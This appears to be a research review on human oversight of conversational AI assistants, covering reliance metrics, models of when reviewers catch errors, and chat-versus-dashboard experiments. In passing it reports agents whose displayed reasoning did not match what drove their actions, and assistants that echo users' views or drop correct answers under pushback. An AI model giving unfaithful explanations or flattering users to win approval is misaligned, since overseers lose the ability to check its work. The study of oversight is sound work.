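# Human oversight of conversational AI assistants: what the evidence shows

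## What human oversight is meant to do, and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that at least one person supervises an AI system, normally with the authority to change what it does or undo its effects. Lawmakers, companies and the makers of AI products rely on it as a safeguard. In office work, the overseer is very often the user. For example, an analyst at a hospital group might have to recommend one of two suppliers of infusion pumps. The analyst gives the tender documents to a conversational assistant (an AI system that people use through open-ended dialogue) and asks which supplier is better. The assistant picks one and gives reasons. The analyst asks two follow-up questions, gets sensible answers, tidies the text and signs the report.

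The board that receives the report treats the analyst's signature as a guarantee that, roughly, someone who knows the field has looked at the assistant's recommendation and would have changed it if it were wrong. Most of the signature's value comes from the second part. If the analyst would have signed whatever the assistant recommended, the board learns nothing about the pumps from the signature. It still learns whom to hold legally responsible, but a person can be responsible for a report even if they would not have corrected its errors.

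### Approving outputs and supervising systems

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must review, approve or make the decision before an AI output takes effect. In what is usually called a "human on the loop" arrangement, the system acts by default, and a person supervises it and steps in when something goes wrong.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises this view, a person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without them. A person on the loop is outside the default process but can prevent, modify or override its output. Baum and Laux count this second, corrective role as oversight in the proper sense. The pump report is an awkward case. The analyst is causally essential because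 nothing goes to the board until they sign, but an analyst who signs every time corrects nothing.

Many real arrangements mix the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and gives an example from a hospital. A radiologist spots a false finding in the AI's output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and rewrites the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Like the analyst, the radiologist both uses the system and oversees it.

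Human oversight covers very different divisions of authority between people and AI. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems sold as human-in-the-loop are better described as AI-in-the-loop, because the person decides and the AI advises. Authority begins to shift to the assistant when it is an agent, which also carries out multi-step tasks, such as running code or editing files, between exchanges with the user. The person may then set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch the work, inspect the result or investigate afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each of these roles gives the person different information and a different workload. If the agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, the request merely notifies the person, who can no longer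 prevent the action.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action in a long chain as impossible. It recommends checkpoints matched to each action's risk and reversibility, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can fail for ordinary reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer must meet four conditions: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the role. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but the conditions are easy to apply to the analyst's daily work.

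To spot an error, the analyst needs knowledge of infusion pumps and access to the tender documents, because the assistant's summary of them may contain the mistake. The analyst also needs time, because a reviewer with a few seconds per item cannot find out what they need to know. If the deadline for an override is short, the reviewer also loses the power to act.

A reviewer's authority to overrule has to be real. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that make no difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. For example, the analyst may be formally allowed to reject the recommendation but know that the purchasing department has already told the supplier about it.

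Reviewers also need a reason to check carefully. An analyst whose manager counts finished reports has a motive not to look too hard. Making reviewers accountable may help, but Sterz and colleagues note that it could backfire. A reviewer who must file a justification for each override, but not for each approval, may let a doubtful output stand.

On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An analyst who could not have seen the error would therefore not be morally responsible for it, even if the analyst's name is on the report.

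### Older findings about people who watch machines

Most of these worries predate AI assistants by decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and, to a lesser degree, cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement removes the practice on which both tasks depend. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again in an emergency, when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

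Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge estimated that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but this was weak because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In the irony closest to the analyst's position, a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", at least in real time and in detail. For people to check the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where this is technically inefficient.

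An assistant's explanation helps people oversee it only if the explanation matches what produced the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which the reasoning that agents displayed did not reflect what drove their actions.

Later researchers named the two main ways oversight fails. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The analyst shows it by accepting a wrong cost comparison that the tender documents contradict, or by not noticing that the assistant never mentioned a product recall. Reliable systems make this bias worse. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn to other work while a system performs well, and that a long run without trouble can make people careless. The other failure is the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in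 which operators who only monitor a system lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on, and perform badly when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues think all of this now applies to AI agents. They argue that users approve one request after another until they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue, and that habitual delegation weakens the skills needed for review. Their paper argues a position from other people's research, some of it self-reports by programmers. The analyst's work also differs from a control-room operator's, since the analyst asks questions and reads answers rather than watching a dial. Dialogue might keep a reviewer alert, but it might also make it more comfortable not to check.

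### What "conversational" covers

The question is hard to settle partly because "more conversational" covers at least six features, which may have different or even opposite effects.

- Fluent language. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers on generative AI, report that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.
- Several turns. A user can come back to a weak point, which may expose an error. Each turn also adds text to read.
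- Explanation on demand. The analyst can ask why one pump scored higher. A good explanation makes the answer cheaper to check, and a bad one can still persuade.
- Adaptation to the user. In one experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, more than 90% of the models' answers to philosophical questions matched the views in the users' self-introductions. A second opinion of that kind is partly the user's own.
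- Replies to objections. The assistant may defend a wrong answer, or abandon a right one. Passi and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly located the Taj Mahal and, when the user asks whether it is sure, apologises and moves it to Australia.
- Action as an agent. The person is now approving deeds as well as statements, often with less view of how the agent arrived at them.

Experiments usually vary only one or two of these. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) compared advice alone with advice plus highlighted words. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) varied highlighted text and a short tutorial. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied explanations and whether the advice came combined or broken down into parts. Such results are evidence about explanations, but they cannot establish what happens when the same system also speaks fluently,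 remembers the user and argues back.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is what a person does with advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

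Researchers most often use a two-step procedure. The person answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. Four measures follow from it:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions that the person changed to match the advice ÷ decisions where the person at first disagreed with it.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
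- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Measures of agreement and switching don't account for whether the person or the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Both exclude cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply thought the same.

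To illustrate the difference, suppose the analyst and a colleague each judge whether the same 20 bids meet a safety requirement. The assistant's advice is right on 14 bids and wrong on 6. The two reviewers' initial answers happen to be identical.

| AI advice | First answer | Bids | Analyst ends right | Colleague ends right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 | 5 |
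| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 | 16 |

The analyst's final answer matches the advice on 9 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 18 of the 20 bids, an agreement fraction of 90%. The analyst initially disagreed with the assistant on 9 bids and switched on 7 of them, a switch fraction of 78%. RAIR is 4/5, or 80%. RSR is 1/4, or 25%, because the analyst was initially right and the assistant wrong on four bids, and the analyst kept the right answer on only one. The analyst ends with 14 right answers out of 20, the same score the assistant would have had without review.

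The colleague has the same agreement fraction (90%) and switch fraction (78%), but their RAIR is 100%, their RSR is 50%, and 16 of their answers are right. A manager who logged only how often staff accepted the advice could not tell these two people apart.

A similar pattern appeared in real data. The 249 participants in *Knowing About Knowing* solved logic problems with advice that was right on four of every six. Participants who underestimated their own score and those who judged it accurately agreed with the AI about equally often (70% and 69%) and switched about equally often (50% and 53%), but their RSR was 67% and 41%, respectively. The size of that gap calls for some caution, because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice in the batch and the researchers sorted people into groups partly by their actual scores.

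RSR can also mislead on its own. In a yes-or-no task, 1 − RSR is the share of cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice in which the person switched to the wrong answer. Someone who cannot tell when the AI is right will accept right and wrong advice equally often, so their RAIR and RSR will add up to about 1. The analyst's sum is close to that, at 1.05, while the colleague's is 1.50.

The control group in a study by Schemmer and colleagues judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. The group's RSR was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But its RAIR was 30%. Participants gave way to right advice in 30% of cases and to wrong advice in 28%, which looks more like general stubbornness than discernment. When participants were shown highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%, a modest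 improvement.

Pooled scores can also hide how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The override rate matters more for a reviewer whose purpose is to stop errors.

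RAIR and RSR are good measures, but they exclude the two bids on which the analyst and the assistant made the same mistake, and the board would want those caught too. The analyst corrected one of the assistant's six errors. That share, the catch rate, is closer to what an analyst promises by signing.

A problem with the two-step procedure is that having participants record their own answer first may slightly reduce the reliance it is meant to measure. Mitchell and colleagues list writing down one's own view beforehand as a way to prevent anchoring, which is being drawn toward a suggestion seen before thinking the question through. The analyst in the opening case had no such protection, because she asked the assistant first and never had an independent answer to record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a procedure of two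 or more steps, 20 relied on novices, and seven simulated the AI.

Passi and colleagues raise a deeper problem with this research. Nearly all of it assumes that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which, but a four-page recommendation can be right about price and wrong about maintenance. They also describe an alternative standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if it is a sensible policy given the AI's record. By that standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should accept the advice of a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. That may be a good policy for an analyst who reviews an assistant's recommendation for a board, but the board is then relying on the assistant's record, and the analyst's review adds very little.

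RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated when no answer is wrong, as when both pumps are safe and the choice depends on how much the hospital values ease of use over price. Experimenters can still measure deference, which means adopting the assistant's choice whether or not any option is objectively right. They can detect it by having the assistant recommend one pump to half the analysts and the other pump to the rest.

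## Theory: when a human reviewer improves the result

An analyst who reviews an assistant's recommendations can correct its mistakes, but can also turn a correct recommendation into a wrong one. Whether the review improves the results depends on how often each happens.

### The error rate after review

Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability p. The reviewer finds and corrects a share h of its errors (the catch rate) and changes a share f of its correct outputs to something wrong (the false override rate). The errors that remain are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

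Error rate after review = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

Review helps if this is lower than p, which means that the errors removed, hp, must outnumber the errors added, (1 − p)f. Rearranging gives the highest false override rate that a useful reviewer can have:

f < hp / (1 − p)

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors fixes 25, but does net harm if they spoil more than 25 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 2.6%. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1%, the same reviewer fixes only five errors and does net harm if they spoil more than five of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 0.5%. A reviewer who improved results before an upgrade may therefore make them worse afterward, even if they still catch errors and spoil correct recommendations at the same rates.

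The analyst who judged 20 bids in the earlier example broke even, catching one of the assistant's six errors and spoiling one of its 14 correct answers. The colleague caught two errors and spoiled no correct answers.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, supervised by doctors who are right in 80%. If the doctors replaced the tool's diagnosis with their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 80%. If they corrected 80% of the tool's errors, they would still improve on it only if they changed fewer than 9% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

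People sometimes override good advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave some professional recruiters a tool that was always right and told them it was right in more than 99% of cases. They followed its advice about 85% of the time, so about 15% of their decisions were wrong.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious. If buying an unsafe pump is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and all the reviewer's false overrides are rejections of good pumps, the limit on f is ten times higher, about 26% in the 5% case. The formula also assumes that every caught error is corrected, so an analyst who spots a wrong cost figure but replaces it with another wrong figure doesn't count as having caught the error.

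### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use a simpler formula that assumes reviewers never make a correct output wrong. Review then cannot make the result worse, and its benefit depends on whether the reviewer makes the effort to do it.

Let c be the cost of a check, mostly the reviewer's time, and L the loss from an error that gets through. A check prevents a loss with probability p·h, so a reviewer who bears the loss should check when

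p·h·L > c

Suppose that properly checking the pump recommendation takes an hour of work worth $60, a wrong choice costs $10,000, and the analyst catches 50% of wrong recommendations.

| Assistant's error rate | Value of a check if the analyst bears the whole loss | Value if the analyst bears a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 5% | $250 | $25 |
| 1% | $50 | $5 |

An analyst who bears the whole loss should check when the error rate is 20% or 5%, but at 1% the analyst would spend $60 to save $50. The break-even error rate is 1.2%, and below it even a conscientious person can reasonably skip the check.

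Analysts rarely bear the whole loss. If a mistake costs the hospital $10,000 but the analyst loses only the equivalent of a tenth of that, in reputation or a lost bonus, the analyst's break-even rate rises to 12%. Between 1.2% and 12%, the hospital benefits from a check that the analyst has no selfish reason to make. An analyst who bears none of the loss never has a selfish reason to check. By contrast, a professional who could lose a licence may check more than the employer would like.

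False overrides further reduce the value of checking. With a false override rate of 1%, the value of a check to someone who bears the whole loss falls from $250 to $155 when the assistant errs 5% of the time. When the assistant errs 1% of the time, the value falls from $50 to minus $49, before subtracting the cost of the analyst's hour.

The obvious remedy is for the hospital to pay for accuracy. Suppose an analyst with no other stake in the result receives a bonus for every correct recommendation. Checking is worthwhile for the analyst only if the bonus is at least c/(p·h), which is $2,400 at an error rate of 5% and $12,000 at 1%. The bonus must be this large because the analyst would collect it nearly every time without checking.

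Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, says a rational manager may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional AI failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also suggests a less drastic option, using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which work to check.

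Yin and colleagues proved that the problem is general. With a fixed bonus per correct output, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes, such as random spot checks or bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that reviewers are self-interested, know p and never have to pay the employer. Fining reviewers for each error would cost the employer little, but if the assistant in the pump example erred 1% of the time, the fine would have to be $12,000, which few analysts could pay.

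Their solution is for the hospital to secretly insert a mistake into 5% of recommendations and pay a bonus only for catching those. A bonus of $2,400 makes the check worthwhile however good the assistant is. The expected cost is 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,400 = $60 per recommendation, the same as the analyst's hour. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, so the researchers suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

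### What makes a check cheap or expensive

The same reasoning explains why, in many experiments, explaining an AI's advice did not stop people from accepting wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the explanations in those experiments had not made the advice easier to check. In one earlier task, people estimated a meal's calories from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients with a calorie estimate for each. Checking the list took about as much effort as making one's own estimate.

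Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but reduced it in harder mazes that took a lot of work to solve alone. Explanations that were easier to read reduced it more. People also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned more money. These results are consistent with people roughly weighing p·h·L against c.

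A maze solution is unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can trace the proposed path with a finger and see whether it hits a wall. An explanation of why one infusion pump is safer contains claims about test results and maintenance records that the analyst has to look up. The explanation could make the recommendation easier to understand without making it much easier to check.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of checking AI's work across the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that a person could judge in seconds. As agents take on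 longer tasks, more work falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI can do a task cheaply but checking the result is too expensive.

Firms may still deploy AI there, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the loss. Such a firm is in the same position, on a larger scale, as the analyst who bears only a tenth of L. The argument depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues doubt that having one AI check another would solve the problem, since both may miss the same errors, but they expect better monitoring tools and training to help. Their paper is a theoretical forecast, and how fast c falls in a given job has to be measured.

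### Effort when the AI improves

So far, h has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on the reviewer's effort, which may fall as the AI gets better.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that must give either an employee or an AI the final say over which project to choose. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E, without any effort. The employee is more likely to identify their own favourite project the more effort they make. If the party with the final say finds no project, the organisation adopts the other's suggestion.

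When the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only if the AI finds no project. When the employee has it, effort also matters if the AI finds one, because the employee may prefer another. Employees therefore work at least as hard with the final say as without it, and either way they work less as E rises.

The employee's drop in effort can be large enough that a better AI leaves the organisation worse off. In the simplest version of the model, the employee wants exactly what the organisation wants, and effort equals 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of finding the best project. Without AI, the employee makes full effort and always finds the best project. With an AI that finds it half the time, effort drops by half, and the chance that at least one of them finds it falls to 75%. This is an extreme case. If effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or the employee's aims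 are far from the organisation's, a better AI always helps.

Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the employee dislikes enough to work at avoiding them. An assistant that adapts to its user has the opposite effect, because the employee makes less effort when they like the AI's choice more. If E is 60% and the employee has the final say, effort is 0.7 when the AI's choice is worth half as much to the employee as their own favourite, and 0.4 when it is worth just as much.

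The AI in their basic model either finds the best project or makes no suggestion, so there are no wrong recommendations to catch. Dell'Acqua built a model that includes them. A recruiter sees the AI's score for a candidate and can either accept it or put in effort to learn the right answer for certain. If the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the recruiter accepts any recommendation that is more than 80% likely to be right. The recruiter makes perfect decisions with a perfect AI, and also with a useless one, because they always check its recommendations. With an AI between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some wrong recommendations. A useless AI does as well as a perfect one only because the model assumes that effort guarantees the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledged this, but argued that under more realistic assumptions a moderately good AI could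 still lead to worse decisions than a weaker one.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the candidates' real test scores were known. One group of recruiters had the perfect tool, one had a tool that was right about 85% of the time, one had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, and one had no tool. Recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.

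The paper offers only thin evidence for its famous finding that people did worse with the better of the two imperfect tools. Recruiters made the right decision 75.4% of the time with the 75% tool, 74.4% with the 85% tool and 72.3% with no tool. The one-point gap between the tools could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

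The result for time is stronger. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the 75% tool spent nine or ten seconds more. Those with the 85% tool took about as long as those with no tool. The weaker tool seems to have made recruiters look harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive.

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice, so their review lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Collins also doubted that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the recruiters' instructions differed in tone as well as in the stated accuracy, describing one tool as having performed "very well" and the other "well".

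The averages allow a rough estimate of h and f. Recruiters followed the 85% tool about 74% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, that rate and their final accuracy imply that they caught about half of the tool's errors (h) and overturned about 22% of its correct recommendations (f). The break-even value of f was about 9%. By these estimates, roughly seven in ten of their wrong decisions came from rejecting good advice, whereas "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests that most would come from accepting bad advice. The same calculation for the 75% tool gives an implausibly high catch rate of about 95%, so these estimates are only a guide.

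A larger experiment found less reason to prefer a weaker AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true or false. People saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. But the information helped more than the lost effort hurt, so showing people the AI's full estimate was still the best policy for any case that a person had to decide.

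People were useful when the AI was unsure. They were right 62% of the time on statements that it rated at 50%. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it, and the researchers found that they failed to mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the clear cases and people decide the rest. Its predicted accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% for people who saw the AI's estimates on every statement.

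This fits the break-even formula. Among cases where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors still helps if they spoil less than a third of the correct answers. Such a policy needs reliable estimates of the AI's confidence, which the researchers obtained by comparing its scores with known answers. The benefit may also shrink as AI models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best policy would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI, even though it would still send people a substantial, though much smaller, share of cases.

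*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that more assistance can lower productivity when it changes people's skills, so the long-run effect may differ from the one measured in a one-hour experiment.

### Rare errors

Effort may not be the only reason that the catch rate h falls. In visual search experiments, people who look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when targets are rare. If the same holds for errors in text, the catch rate falls as the assistant improves. Suppose it drops from 50% to 30% as the assistant's error rate drops from 5% to 1%. The false override rate must then stay under 0.3%, rather than the 0.5% that would apply if the catch rate had stayed at 50%.

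How much this matters depends on why people miss rare targets. Those who give up sooner find fewer targets, while those who have become more willing to conclude that nothing is there also raise fewer false alarms, so f falls along with h. The second kind of reviewer gradually stops making any difference, but does not make the results worse.

The effect may not carry over to reading. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a wrong maintenance cost in a report looks just like a right one. The analyst has to open the tender documents to find the error, so misses happen more often because the analyst didn't check the figure than because they overlooked something visible. Rarity would still matter, because checking seems less worthwhile when errors are rare.

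In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent less time on confident AI estimates, which is at least consistent with this. But they saw a probability beside every statement, so they may have been reacting to the number rather than to a long run of correct outputs. A direct test would plant the same errors in similar documents at different rates and compare how often reviewers catch them.

### What conversation could change

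A conversational assistant can affect all of these quantities, and each of them could move in either direction.

| Quantity | How conversation could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate as the reviewer sees it | An obvious slip or an admission of doubt puts the reviewer on guard | Fluent answers make errors seem rarer than they are |
| Cost of a check (c) | The assistant points to the page with the test result | Each answer adds more claims to check |
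| Catch rate (h) | A follow-up question exposes a contradiction | A persuasive wrong answer settles the reviewer's doubt |
| False override rate (f) | The assistant explains why the reviewer's objection is mistaken | The assistant gives in to a mistaken objection |

Reviewers decide whether to check based on the error rate they perceive. Suppose the assistant is wrong 20% of the time but sounds as if it were wrong 5% of the time. The analyst who bears a tenth of the loss then values a check at $25 instead of $100, and skips it because it costs $60.

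Arguments can have the same effect when they come from a source the reviewer has already read. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information although both rest on the same evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Suppose the analyst reads a test report that multiplies the odds that pump A is the safer one by four. Starting from even odds, the analyst should now be 80% sure. The assistant has read the same report and also recommends pump A. If the analyst counts this as a second piece of evidence of equal strength, the odds become 16 to 1 and the analyst is 94% sure. If the assistant restates the report in reply to a follow-up question and the analyst counts that too, the odds become 64 to 1, or more than 98%. The analyst should still be only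 80% sure, because the assistant's answers add no new evidence about the pump.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the damage depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, even a fairly weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone. By this reasoning, an assistant helps the analyst most when it brings up something the analyst has not read, such as a recall notice, and least when it restates the tender documents, even if it restates them well.

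Dialogue with the assistant could easily improve or worsen the results of human review. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer, without dialogue, catches 50% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs, the error rate after review is about 3.5%. If dialogue raises the catch rate to 60% and halves the false override rate, the error rate falls to about 2.5%. If dialogue instead lowers the catch rate to 20% and doubles the false override rate, the error rate rises to 5.9%, which is worse than no review at all. We cannot tell from theory alone which case is closer to the truth, because theory puts no useful limits on how much dialogue changes these two rates.

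## Experiments that compare chat with other interfaces

The most direct way to test whether dialogue helps reviewers is to give them the same advice through different interfaces and count the errors they miss. Few researchers have done this with chat, and most of their studies used online volunteers, short tasks and language models that are now several generations old.

### Chat against a dashboard

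*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest match to the question. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that show what drove a model's prediction. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each application listed eleven facts, such as income and credit history. People first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction, which was right in 70% of cases, and decided again.

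The groups differed in how they could explore the reasons for the prediction:

- The control group saw the prediction and no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation, including which facts had counted most and what change to the application would reverse the prediction.
- The scripted chat group got the same five explanations from a simple chatbot by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
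- The steered chat group used a version of that chatbot that kept returning to the three facts they had given as reasons for their first decision.
- The open chat group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and put the results into prose.

| | Accuracy | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR | Catch rate | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
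| Control | 62% | 74% | 31% | 35% | 57% | 30% | 24% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 57% | 50% | 29% | 15% | 14% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 58% | 60% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 57% | 52% | 26% | 15% | 15% |
| Open chat | 63% | 89% | 57% | 48% | 11% | 7% | 13% |

The first five columns are He and colleagues' averages. The last two follow from accuracy and agreement, as they did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

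Accuracy differed little between groups, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.059). But the open chat group caught far fewer errors than the control group, and it also rejected fewer correct predictions. Out of 100 predictions, 30 would be wrong. The control group corrected nine of those and wrongly rejected 17 of the 70 correct ones, which left it with 62 right decisions. The open chat group corrected two and wrongly rejected nine, which left it with 63. Either group would have reached 70 by accepting every prediction.

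Chat caused only part of that fall. The dashboard alone halved the catch rate, and the scripted chatbot did about as badly as the dashboard. Only open chat had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard, and He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Each person's RSR is also based on at most three decisions, because only three of the ten predictions were wrong. It is plausible that open conversation made people give up right answers more readily, but the evidence for this is one unplanned comparison.

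The open chat group took the longest, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 52 for the scripted chatbot, 45 for the steered chatbot, 34 for the dashboard and 22 for the control group. Some of the extra time went on using the interface, and chat users had to open at least two explanations per applicant. Still, a manager who treated time spent as a sign of careful review would have ranked the groups in almost the reverse of the correct order.

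He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding how something works in more detail than one does. On this account, people who explored the explanations thought they understood how the model judged loans, and so trusted it on cases where it was wrong. Some of the results fit this account. When people named the three facts that mattered most, the open chat group matched the model's actual ranking less closely than the other groups with explanations did, although it rated the explanations about as clear and useful as they did. Across the experiment, people who reported more understanding and trust tended to over-rely on the model more.

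The trust scores fit this explanation less well. If a false sense of understanding raised trust, the open chat group should have trusted the model most, but its trust scores were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations (a difference that could be chance). The researchers also inferred this false sense of understanding rather than measuring it. A direct test would ask people to rate their understanding, explain a prediction step by step, and then rate their understanding again.

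This experiment has a more basic limit as a test of checking. The explanations described what the model had weighed but contained no new facts about whether the applicant would repay, and participants had nothing to look up. That makes checking much harder than in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues, or for the pump analyst, who can open the tender documents. The results from He and colleagues show that an explanation people cannot verify can lead them to abandon a right answer, and that fluent conversation may do so more effectively than charts, but they are much less informative about a chatbot that points to evidence.

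A newer paper, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), appears to confirm the result. In the study, 57 people with some knowledge of machine learning checked 20 security alerts from a drone network, six of which were wrong. RSR was 57% without explanations, 29% with a dashboard and 11% with a chatbot. Accuracy was higher with the dashboard (74%) and the chatbot (71%) than without explanations (62%).

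Nguyen and colleagues' results should not count as a second experiment. Their figures for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to those of the control, dashboard and open chat groups in He and colleagues' loan experiment, including the standard deviations and test statistics. Different people judging drone alerts instead of loans would not produce the same numbers to two decimal places. Differences of this size among 57 people should give test statistics about a quarter as large as those reported. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan experiment or explain the match.

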